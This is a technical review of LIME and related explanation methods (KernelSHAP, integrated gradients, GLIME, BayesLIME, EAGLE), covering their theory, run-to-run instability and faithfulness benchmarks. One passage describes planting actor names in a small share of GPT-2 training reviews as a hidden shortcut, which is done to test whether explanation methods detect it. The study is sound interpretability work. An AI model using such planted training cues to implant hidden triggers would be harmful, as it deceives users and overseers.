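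Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a column converges to the model's own coefficient multiplied by a gap. The gap is the column's average value inside the range that contains the original's value minus its average outside that range, with samples weighted by proximity. If the model ignores a column, LIME's coefficient converges to zero, as desired. But two columns that matter equally to the model can get very different coefficients, because their gaps may differ.

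One test used a table with ten columns and the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with 10,000 samples and a kernel width of 1. LIME gave the first column a coefficient of 11.4 and the second −4.1, although the model's own coefficients have the same size. Changing the width to 0.53 made the second column's coefficient vanish.

At that width, the weighted average inside the range equalled the average outside it. The kernel width determines how strongly the weights pull the centre of the samples towards the original. If the centre lands exactly in the middle of the original's range, the values above and below the range balance out. The first column kept a clearly non-zero coefficient, so the problem is not that the kernel is narrow enough to make every coefficient collapse.

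Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the surrogate generally gives the wrong output for the original input, even though the model is linear, because a yes-or-no variable for a range can't represent a slope within that range. They conclude that users shouldn't attach much importance to the size of the coefficients.

This exact failure can't occur with a linear model of an image, where the kernel width has no effect, but it can occur with nonlinear classifiers. The coefficient of the word "came" changed sign as the kernel widened, so it must have been zero at some width in between.

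### The link to integrated gradients

Few image classifiers are linear, but the formula for linear models suggests approximating a smooth network with a linear model and explaining that model instead. The network's gradient at the original image is a poor choice for the linear model's coefficients, because it can be almost zero where the network is confident.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. An explanation based on that gradient would treat x as nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients, an explanation method from 2017, solves this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input r to the actual input x:

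IG_u = (x_u − r_u) × (the average gradient for pixel u along the line from r to x)

In the example, the average gradient is 0.993, so the method attributes the whole rise to x. In general, the values for all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(r).

Garreau and Mardaoui used LIME's replacement image as the reference image for integrated gradients and the average gradients as the coefficients of the linear model. The formula for linear models then predicts that a superpixel's LIME coefficient is roughly the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

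To test this prediction, they compared the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients under the two methods. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, and 1,000 photographs from the 2017 ImageNet competition. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share three superpixels score 3/7, or about 0.43.

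| Images | Network | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 hidden layer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 layers | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 layers | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

If an image has 60 superpixels, random lists would score about 0.05 for five superpixels and 0.06 for ten. The overlap is therefore far above chance, but it falls as the networks get deeper. The one-layer network, for which the approximation is almost perfect, had an accuracy of only 35%. For the accurate ImageNet networks, the two methods shared about half of their top five regions, and the coefficients differed considerably.

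The overlap doesn't show that either explanation is right. Both methods compare the photograph with the same replacement image, so a poor replacement could distort both explanations in the same way. The approximation also fails for a random forest, whose output is flat almost everywhere, so all its integrated gradients are zero. Where the approximation works, it takes much less computation, with 20 gradient calculations instead of LIME's 1,000 queries, but it requires access to the model's internals.

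### KernelSHAP and Shapley values

In the detector results, a rule that needs ten superpixels gives each of them a coefficient of 0.002, but LIME's objective doesn't establish whether that value is correct. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) listed properties that an explanation should have, then looked for the regression that produces explanations with those properties.

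They considered explanations that, like LIME's, consist of an intercept plus a number for each part, and required three properties:

- Local accuracy: the surrogate's output for the complete input equals the model's.
- Missingness: a part that is absent from the original input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that adding a part raises the output by at least as much as before in every combination, the part's coefficient doesn't fall.

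Only the Shapley values have all three properties. Every part starts switched off, and the parts are switched on one at a time. The Shapley value of part j is the change in the output when j is switched on, averaged over all possible orders. For a rule that needs p parts, the output changes only when the last of them is switched on. Each is last in 1/p of the orders, so each gets 1/p.

Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted regression returns exactly these values if it has no penalty, covers every presence vector, and uses the weight

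π(z) = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

Here d is the number of parts, k is the number that are on, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of d. This version of the regression is called KernelSHAP. The table compares its weights with LIME's default weights for an input with ten parts.

| Parts on | LIME weight | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
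| 5 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | infinite |

An infinite weight forces the surrogate to match the model exactly. The software imposes the two exact matches as constraints and fits the rest of the regression normally. The match on the empty input fixes the intercept at the model's output with every part off. The match on the full input then makes the coefficients add up to the difference between the two outputs. KernelSHAP's main practical advantage is that its coefficients divide this known total. For the detector that needs ten superpixels, each gets 0.1, and together they account for the whole prediction.

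The "food" model shows how the three ways of sampling and weighting differ. The first two columns assume a wide kernel and LIME's sampling rules for images and text.

| Word | Coin flips | Text sampling | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| about | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| everything | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1 |

All three agree on the ranking, but only the Shapley values add up to the model's output of 1.

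The first column also has an established meaning, because LIME's wide-kernel formula for images computes exactly the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this value, which averages a part's effect over all combinations of the other parts with equal weight. With 60 superpixels, nearly all combinations have about half the others on, so the Banzhaf value mostly reflects a part's effect in a half-covered image. The Shapley value gives the same total weight to each possible number of other parts that are on, from 0 to 59.

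Lundberg and Lee argue that LIME's own settings are heuristic and violate local accuracy, consistency or both. For images with a wide kernel, they violate only local accuracy. Consistency holds because if a part's effect rises in every combination, the plain average of its effects rises too. The lack of local accuracy is a problem for dividing up a prediction, where the total needs to be right, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to find the most influential regions.

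#### What KernelSHAP gives up

KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric and don't favour samples close to the original, so an input with only one part on counts as much as an input with only one part off. The surrogate also has to match the model exactly on the empty input, a blank text or an entirely grey image, which is about as unnatural as an altered input can be. KernelSHAP measures every coefficient relative to this input, which LIME's default weighting almost ignores.

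The uniqueness proof also assumes that the replacement values have already been chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the model f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. If the reference values are both 0, each input gets 1/2. If the reference is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct Shapley values because each compares the inputs with a different reference.

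Ideally, the output for a partly hidden input would be the model's average output given the visible parts. LIME instead fills the hidden parts with fixed values. To justify this, Lundberg and Lee have to assume that the parts are independent and the model is linear. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are not independent, and a linear model would be easy to explain without LIME or Lundberg and Lee's own method.

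KernelSHAP has no sparsity limit either, so its exact form gives every part a coefficient. If the smaller coefficients are hidden, the rest no longer add up to the total. Exact calculation also requires the model's output on all 2^d presence vectors, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as generally infeasible above 20 features. For larger inputs, KernelSHAP samples the vectors as LIME does, so it only estimates the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression needs fewer queries than estimating each Shapley value separately for similar accuracy.

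KernelSHAP also fails to show how words interact. A spam filter that flags texts containing both of two words and one that flags texts containing either word get the same Shapley values, 1/2 for each word. LIME's equally weighted regression gives the two filters different intercepts, but KernelSHAP fixes the intercept at the output for an empty text, which is 0 for both filters, so their surrogate models are identical.

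## Why repeated runs disagree and how many samples are needed

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input with the same settings return slightly different coefficients. These coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, and a run of 1,000 or 5,000 samples only estimates those values.

### Three sources of variation

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues distinguished three reasons why LIME's explanations vary: the random sampling, the user's settings, and differences between inputs. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same inputs and counted how often K-Lasso selected each feature.

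Zhang and colleagues' text classifiers used naive Bayes, which treats each word as independent evidence, and reached 91% and 92% accuracy on two pairs of newsgroups. For one post from the electronics and cryptography pair, all 100 runs selected the same three words: "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For another post, the selected words were mostly uninformative. Zhang and colleagues count this contrast as a source of uncertainty in LIME, but this is doubtful because they left very common words in the classifier's input, and the classifier may really have relied on them for the second post. If it did, LIME was right, and the contrast is a reason to trust the classifier less, not LIME.

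To test the settings, they generated artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and a rule based on three of the features set the labels in each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In three of the regions, LIME mostly selected the features that the tree used to divide the data and missed the ones that mattered within the region. For one of these points, LIME found the three local features when the samples were drawn from a range a tenth as wide. The forest only approximates the known rules, so they are an imperfect check on LIME's explanations of the forest, but the change shows how much the selection depends on the sampling range.

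More samples reduce only the first kind of variation. The user still has to choose which range to sample from, and differences between inputs remain.

### How quickly the random error shrinks

A rough formula for images follows from the sampling rule. With a wide kernel, a superpixel's coefficient is essentially the difference between two averages, one over the N/2 samples that show the superpixel and one over the N/2 that hide it. Let s be the standard deviation of the gaps between the classifier's outputs and the surrogate's. Each average then has a random error of about s/√(N/2), and their difference has an error of about

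2s/√N

The default weights increase this error by only a few per cent. If s is 0.1, a run of 1,000 samples gives each coefficient an error of about 0.006. Two superpixels with limit coefficients of 0.20 and 0.15 will then almost never swap ranks, but two with coefficients of 0.012 and 0.010 will swap in about four runs out of ten.

Runs therefore tend to agree on the few most important parts and disagree on the less important ones. A user can reduce the disagreement without extra computation by showing fewer parts. Drawing more samples also reduces it, but halving the random error takes four times as many. Increasing the number of samples from 5,000 to 50,000, which stabilised LIME's explanations of pathology reports, would cut the random error to about a third.

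### The sample sizes in the theorems

Mardaoui and Garreau proved how many samples are enough for a text explanation to come within a distance ε of its limit, with a probability of at least 1 − η. Garreau and Mardaoui proved the equivalent for images. Apart from constants, and for a classifier that returns probabilities, the sample sizes are

text: d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

images: d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

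where d is the number of parts and ν is the kernel width. The ε² gives the same rule as above, that half the error takes four times the samples. The logarithm means that extra confidence is cheap.

The other factors are enormous at the default width of 0.25, where 1/ν² is 16.

| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential factor | 3 × 10⁶⁹ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Multiplied by d⁹ or d⁷, for 60 parts | 3 × 10⁸⁵ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

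An input with 60 parts has only about 10¹⁸ presence vectors. Testing each of them once would be enough to calculate the limit exactly, so the theorems require far more samples than necessary. They guarantee the result for every possible classifier but don't show that fewer samples would fail. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that the required number becomes unreasonably large for long texts or narrow kernels. In their experiments, the default 5,000 samples came close to the limit for a review with 35 distinct words.

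The bounds are large partly because they depend on the smallest possible weight, although a typical image sample has a weight of about 0.5. At the default width, the smallest possible weight is about 0.0003, and e^(4/ν²) is the eighth power of its reciprocal. Garreau and Mardaoui think the better rate for images is an artefact of the proof, so the bounds can't be used to tell whether texts need more samples than images.

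### GLIME's diagnosis

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced LIME's instability to very small proximity weights. They measured the straight-line distance between presence vectors. The square of this distance is simply the number of parts that are off, so a sample with m parts off has the weight

π(z) = exp(−m/σ²)

At σ = 0.25, each additional missing part divides a sample's weight by about nine million. If an image has 20 superpixels, a typical sample has ten of them off and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample with one superpixel off has a weight of only 10⁻⁷, and coin flips produce a sample with at most one off about once in 50,000 draws.

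With such weights, the ridge penalty dominates and shrinks every coefficient almost to zero, as Visani and colleagues found for tabular data. The ranking then depends on the tiny differences that remain, which come almost entirely from the sample closest to the original. If that sample has three superpixels off and a lower probability than the original, those three get the largest coefficients, regardless of which of them caused the drop. The next run will have a different closest sample, so different superpixels will rank in the top three.

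Tan and colleagues' remedy is to build the weight into the sampling, the same idea that Gaudel and colleagues had used. Because the weight above is a product with one factor for each missing part, weighting fair coin flips is equivalent to flipping biased coins. Their method GLIME-Binomial keeps each part with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and weights all samples equally. With unlimited samples, it converges to the same coefficients as LIME. A second version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of switching parts off. It needs no replacement colour, but it explains a different neighbourhood.

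#### The experiments

Tan and colleagues took one photograph from each of 100 ImageNet classes and explained the predictions of ResNet18, a fairly small image network. They fixed the segmentation so that only the sampling varied, ran each method with ten random seeds, and used the Jaccard index to compare the 20 superpixels with the largest coefficients across runs. At a width of 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. This is close to chance, since two random lists of 20 from an image with 40 superpixels would score about 0.33. Both versions of GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples. Tests on a second image network and on 100 film reviews also favoured GLIME.

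They also removed parts of LIME one at a time. Dropping the weights made LIME clearly more stable at small widths. Dropping the penalty helped only a little, because the small weights still left the regression with too few samples that had any influence. The small weights are therefore the underlying problem, and the penalty is secondary.

The GLIME paper's claim that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME is weaker than it sounds. The appendix proves that a sample size of order d⁵ · 2^(4d) · e^(4/σ²) is enough for LIME, compared with d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) for GLIME-Binomial. These are upper bounds on how many samples each method needs, so the larger bound for LIME doesn't prove that LIME needs more.

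Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5 in two tests, each with ten participants. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding of the image. GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96, and GLIME scored higher on seven of the ten images. For incorrect predictions, participants rated how well the explanation helped them understand the mistake, and GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. If LIME ran at the same width as in the main experiments, participants were comparing GLIME with a nearly random ranking, so the gap is weak evidence of how LIME would compare at a sensible setting.

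### Whether the diagnosis applies to the package

The result depends on the distance measure. The appendix of *GLIME* specifies the LIME package's default width of 0.25 with straight-line distance, which the 2016 paper on LIME recommends for images. But the package's documentation pairs that width with cosine distance. With cosine distance, a sample with half its superpixels off has a weight of 0.50, whether the image has 20 superpixels or 200, and the penalty barely affects the coefficients.

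Tan and colleagues therefore correctly explain why LIME fails in the configuration they tested, but not why its explanations vary at the package's defaults. Their result is still a useful warning against changing the distance without changing the width. Another explanation library, from DEEL-AI, defaults to straight-line distance with a width of 45. According to its documentation, the width has to change with the size of the input, or all the similarities will be close to zero.

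The results at σ = 5 are the most relevant to the package's defaults because, at this width, a sample with half of an image's 40 superpixels switched off has a weight of about 0.45, close to the package's 0.50. The table gives GLIME-Binomial's scores at each width and the chance, calculated from the formula, that any given part is switched off.

| Width (σ) | Chance a part is off | Jaccard, 128 samples | Jaccard, 1,024 samples |
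|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

At σ = 5, GLIME-Binomial is almost the same as LIME's fair coin flips with equal weights, so its score of 0.66 is a reasonable estimate for a default run of the package. At that score, two runs share about 16 of their top 20 superpixels. The score is much better than the 0.4 that Tan and colleagues report for LIME, but about four of the 20 superpixels still differ by chance between runs.

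The nearly perfect score in the first row is suspicious. At a width of 0.25, with 1,024 samples per run and 40 superpixels in the image, only about one run in 200 would switch off even a single superpixel. Nearly every run would consist of 1,024 copies of the unaltered photograph, which contain no information about any superpixel. Either the experiments departed from the published formula, or the runs agree because almost none of them altered the image. At the widths where GLIME-Binomial alters the images, a few hundred samples are not enough for a stable top 20.

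### Sampling until the selection settles

A method can keep sampling until the choice of parts is statistically clear, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance. *S-LIME* (Stabilized-LIME; Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a hypothesis test to determine how many samples a stable explanation needs. The test relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the error of an average over many samples follows a bell curve of known width. This method is unrelated to Gaudel and colleagues' S-LIME.

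By the error formula above, with s = 0.1, about 120 samples are enough to rank a superpixel with a coefficient of 0.20 above one with 0.15 in 97.5% of runs. For coefficients of 0.012 and 0.010, the same confidence takes about 77,000 samples. A test of this kind stops early when the important parts stand out, but uses most of its queries on near-ties, where the order hardly matters to the reader. Tan and colleagues describe the increase in S-LIME's computing time as substantial.

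### Error bars from Bayesian regression

Another approach is to leave the variation in place and report its size. Bayesian regression starts with a prior, which is a description of how plausible different coefficients are before any data is seen, and updates it with the samples. This gives a range of plausible coefficients for each part instead of a single number.

BayesLIME, a method from 2021, works this way. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, give its central estimate as

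V · ZᵀWy, where V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the ridge regression formula with a penalty of 1. On the same samples, BayesLIME therefore returns the same coefficients as a ridge fit without a separate intercept, and adds a range around each. A user can see that two parts are too close to rank, but the estimates themselves are no more stable.

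BayLIME can include existing knowledge about the coefficients in its prior. Because this prior is the same in every run, it makes the estimated coefficients more similar across runs. A strong prior will make them agree even if the prior is wrong.

The ranges also leave out the error that comes from using a linear model. The regression treats every difference between the surrogate and the classifier as random noise. But most classifiers always return the same output for the same input, so the differences come from interactions and other behaviour that a linear model can't represent. For the spam filter that needs both "free" and "prize", enough samples would shrink the ranges almost to nothing, but the surrogate would still be wrong about every text.

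### Choosing informative samples

Chugh and colleagues use the uncertainty to decide which sample to query next. Their method, EAGLE, gives each candidate z the score

π(z) · zᵀVz

The second factor is large when z contains parts whose coefficients are still uncertain, and the proximity weight favours candidates close to the original.

In a made-up example, a text has two words, A and B, and the first four samples contain both. These samples give good information about the words' joint effect but none about how to divide it between them. The table shows the scores at the default weights, and again after EAGLE queries the text with only A.

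| Candidate | Weight | zᵀVz | Score | Score after querying A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A alone | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| B alone | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

At first, A alone and B alone tie for the highest score. After EAGLE queries A, B scores highest. BayesLIME selects its samples similarly but leaves out the weight, so it may choose candidates far from the original.

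The scores don't depend on the classifier's outputs, because V contains only the presence vectors and their weights. EAGLE can therefore rank candidates without querying the classifier, but it can't detect regions where the classifier behaves unexpectedly and sample more there.

Chugh and colleagues tested EAGLE on four tabular data sets and two image data sets, with 50 inputs from each and 500 queries per explanation. EAGLE started with ten random samples, then repeatedly chose the best ten from 1,000 candidates. The table shows the average Jaccard index for the top five features on three of the data sets. COMPAS contains criminal justice records, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

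| Method | COMPAS | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| BayLIME | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| BayesLIME | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GLIME | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

EAGLE was more stable than LIME on all six data sets, though only slightly on COMPAS. The two Bayesian methods were about as stable as LIME, as the formula suggests. GLIME was the most stable method on ImageNet but less stable than LIME on the other five data sets, which contradicts Tan and colleagues, who found that it was consistently more stable. Chugh and colleagues used a kernel width that grows with the square root of the number of features, which prevents the collapse in weights seen in the earlier experiments.

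EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce overall uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500, which is 22% to 38% fewer. EAGLE chooses its samples to improve almost exactly this measure, so the comparison favours it. A fairer test measures whether the signs and ranks of the coefficients agree between runs. By that measure, EAGLE needed 52% to 88% fewer queries to match BayesLIME's result at 500, though it didn't match it on every input.

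A method that needs fewer queries can still take longer. On COMPAS, an explanation with 500 queries took EAGLE 8.2 seconds, BayesLIME 14.6 seconds and LIME 0.11 seconds. At that rate, LIME could use roughly 40,000 samples in the time EAGLE takes for 500, which would reduce its random error about ninefold. Choosing samples carefully is worthwhile when each query is slow or expensive, but a random forest is fast enough that drawing more random samples is better.

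Chugh and colleagues also prove that a much smaller sample is enough than in the earlier theorems, but they assume that the classifier is linear apart from random noise. Their sample size grows at least with the square of d, the number of parts. This is because their formula is proportional to d and also divides by a constant that measures how evenly the samples cover all the coefficients, which is at most 1/d under their assumptions.

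### Agreement is not accuracy

The easiest way to make runs agree is to fix the random seed, which the package allows. Every run then draws the same samples and returns the same coefficients, but this does not reduce the error in those coefficients.

Agreement between independent runs is only limited evidence that an explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to reproduce the risk scores in the COMPAS data, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two people whom COMPAS rated high-risk. LIME consistently selected the same five features: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. The researchers considered the explanations trustworthy because the runs agreed with each other and the two people's explanations matched. But on their artificial data, LIME tended to select the features that divided the data rather than the ones that mattered near the point, and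 more samples from the same range would have made it do so more consistently. Similarly, replacing a uniform sky with its own mean colour doesn't change the image, so LIME gives the sky a coefficient of zero in every run, even if the classifier uses nothing else.

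## Tests of faithfulness against the model

An explanation is faithful if the parts it ranks highest are the ones that most affect the classifier's output. A high R² doesn't establish this, because R² only measures how well the surrogate fits the classifier's outputs on LIME's own altered inputs. A better check is to compare the explanation with what the classifier is independently known to rely on, but nobody knows this for most neural networks. Researchers therefore either build classifiers that rely on known features, or remove the highlighted parts and measure how the output changes.

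### The 2016 simulations

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments without human subjects, using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews that the classifiers had to label positive or negative. They compared LIME with three other ways of choosing up to ten words:

- "Parzen" follows Baehrens and colleagues. It imitates the whole classifier with a smooth function and ranks words by the gradient.
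- "Greedy" resembles the method of Martens and Provost. It removes the most influential word, then the next, until the predicted class changes or it has removed ten.
- "Random" picks ten words by chance.

The first experiment used decision trees and logistic regressions that relied on at most ten words for any review, so the words each classifier used were known. LIME recovered over 90% of these words on average, for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews. Greedy did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, since removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

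The result is good evidence that LIME finds the words that simple classifiers use. However, irrelevant words don't lower the score. If a tree used only four words to classify a review, a list of those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. The test also used 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the package's default for text.

The second experiment tested whether explanations help users decide which predictions to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random 25% of the words untrustworthy, as stand-ins for features like email headers. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if it changed when all those words were removed from the review. A simulated user then judged each prediction from its explanation alone. With LIME and Parzen, the user removed the untrustworthy words from the linear model and rejected the prediction if the linear model's output changed. With greedy and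 random, which give no coefficients, the user rejected the prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy word.

LIME had the highest F1 score for all four classifiers on both sets of reviews. F1 penalises both rejecting good predictions and accepting bad ones. But the rule for the greedy and random methods is harsh, because the user rejects a prediction if its explanation contains any untrustworthy word. A random list of ten words has a 94% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so the user rejects almost everything. The comparison with Parzen is fairer because the user applies the same rule to Parzen and LIME.

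The third experiment was about choosing between classifiers. The researchers added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. A classifier that relied on these words would therefore look better in validation than it was. The researchers trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 percentage points.

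The simulated user looked at explanations of a few validation reviews, marked every artificial word in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with greedy, regardless of the number of explanations shown. With parzen, the user did only slightly better than guessing. LIME did best when its selection step, submodular pick, chose the reviews. Submodular pick repeatedly adds the review whose explanation covers the most important words not yet shown. It helped most when the user saw only a few reviews.

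The simulated user follows the explanations mechanically, recognises every artificial word and never forgets one. The last two experiments therefore show that the explanations contain useful information, but people may use it less effectively than the simulated user does.

### Planted cues in neural classifiers

Neural networks are too complicated to restrict to ten words, but researchers can plant a cue in the training data and check that the network learned it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did this by training GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, altering 0.3% of the training set. Swapping in the "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, which shows that the network used the cue.

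The researchers then explained 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name. A faithful method should give the planted name a higher score. LIME separated the names better than integrated gradients did, and about as well as the researchers' own method, which uses the network's internal attention values. Their method left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off, and needed one run of the network per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

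This is strong evidence for LIME on one type of cue, but a name that affects the prediction almost regardless of context is an easy case. The researchers also ignored the signs of the scores, so the test doesn't show whether those signs were correct.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, shows why it is important to check that the model uses the cue. Delaunay studied language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. In one test, Delaunay instructed the models to classify a routine medical note as needing immediate care if the note contained a code word such as "velvet". The smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, followed such rules only 33.7% of the time. When it ignored the rule, an explanation that highlighted "velvet" might look right to the tester but be wrong about the model.

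### Removing and restoring the highlighted words

Most benchmarks need no known answer. They remove words in the order the explanation ranks them and record the classifier's output after each step. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − the average output as words are removed, most important first

sufficiency = f(x) − the average output as words are added to an empty text, most important first

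High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Comprehensiveness is the model's original score for the predicted class minus its average score as the top-ranked features are removed. Sufficiency instead subtracts the average score when only the top-ranked features are kept. Deletion and insertion scores, which are more common for images, are essentially these two averages. A low deletion score and high comprehensiveness are therefore not independent evidence when both average over every removal step.

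Suppose a classifier gives a text a probability of 0.9 of being positive if it contains "great" or "superb", and 0.1 otherwise. For the text "great superb film", the output is 0.9 for the full text, then 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 as "great", "superb" and "film" are removed in that order. The average of the four outputs is 0.5, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
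|---|---|---|
| great, superb, film | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| great, film, superb | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| film, great, superb | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Only comprehensiveness penalises the second ranking for putting "superb" last, because one positive word is enough to restore the prediction. Leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of removing it alone, gives all three words a score of zero, so it doesn't distinguish between the rankings. LIME gives "great" and "superb" positive coefficients because some of its samples lack both.

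*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) compared methods on a neural classifier of short film-review sentences. One method was a direct search, which builds rankings word by word and keeps the 100 that score best on the two measures combined.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.03 |
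| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Random order | 0.22 | 0.21 |

LIME came closest to the search. Such results are one reason researchers still use it. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses LIME and KernelSHAP to study language models because both tend to do well on faithfulness tests.

Delaunay found a similar pattern in 2026, using 100 inputs to Tev1-0.8B. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other was to rate the urgency of artificial emergency-room notes. The table gives the scores for the multiple-choice version of each task. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

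| Method | Sentence pairs, deletion | Sentence pairs, insertion | Medical notes, deletion | Medical notes, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

All three methods are far better than a random order. KernelSHAP beats LIME in every column, but LIME has slightly higher comprehensiveness on both tasks. Delaunay's version of comprehensiveness covers at most the top half of the ranking, so LIME may be better at finding the few most important words and KernelSHAP at ordering the rest. On a yes-or-no version of the medical task, LIME was better on both deletion and insertion.

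For images, the choice between deletion and insertion can also affect which method scores best. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that deletion gives better scores to explanations that pick out small, sharp regions, while insertion gives better scores to ones that spread importance more widely.

### Why deletion tests favour LIME

Comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing words, which is also what LIME estimates. A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change, so the test favors LIME over gradients. The test is still useful, but a high score shows that LIME predicts the effects of deletion well, which may not be what the user wants to know.

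The test can also repeat LIME's mistakes. If both hide a uniform sky by replacing it with its mean colour, the image doesn't change, so the test will confirm LIME's coefficient of zero even if the classifier relies entirely on the sky.

Unnatural inputs cause a related problem. When Delaunay replaced words with "[MASK]" instead of deleting them, the comprehensiveness of LIME's rankings on the sentence pairs fell from 0.66 to 0.58, while that of random rankings rose from 0.20 to 0.30. Masking arbitrary words evidently disturbs the model more than deleting them does, so part of any score obtained with masks is due to the masks themselves.

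Zhou and Shah also prove that leave-one-out is the best possible method on two other published measures: whether removing the top word changes the decision, and how well the scores match the effects of removing each word alone. Yet leave-one-out came fifth of seven in their table above. They point out that for any explanation method, someone can design a measure on which it scores best. If a measure really defines a good explanation, they argue, it makes more sense to search directly for the ranking that scores best than to use LIME and hope it scores well. They found little sign that their search exploited flaws in the measure, since its rankings also did well on most other tests.

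This freedom of choice makes published comparisons harder to trust. Knab and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate variants of LIME, and report that researchers often choose measures that confirm their own claims.

### Why human-marked evidence is a different test

Some benchmarks compare the parts of the input that an explanation highlights with evidence that people marked. This measures whether the explanation looks reasonable, and it would measure faithfulness only if the classifier used the same evidence as people.

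Each of Delaunay's medical notes contains one or two sentences with the symptoms that should determine its urgency, along with irrelevant details. For notes the model classified correctly, Delaunay measured the share of top-ranked words that came from the symptom sentences. It was 55–56% for leave-one-out, 50–52% for LIME, about 48% for KernelSHAP and 33% for a random order. The deletion test on the same task ranked leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP in the opposite order.

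The notes don't guarantee that the model used the symptoms, even when its answer was right. There is also direct evidence that it uses shortcuts. On sentence pairs designed to mislead any model that relies on shared words, its accuracy fell from 86% to 66%, while its average confidence was still 88%. A faithful explanation of the model should sometimes highlight shared words that no person would mark as evidence.

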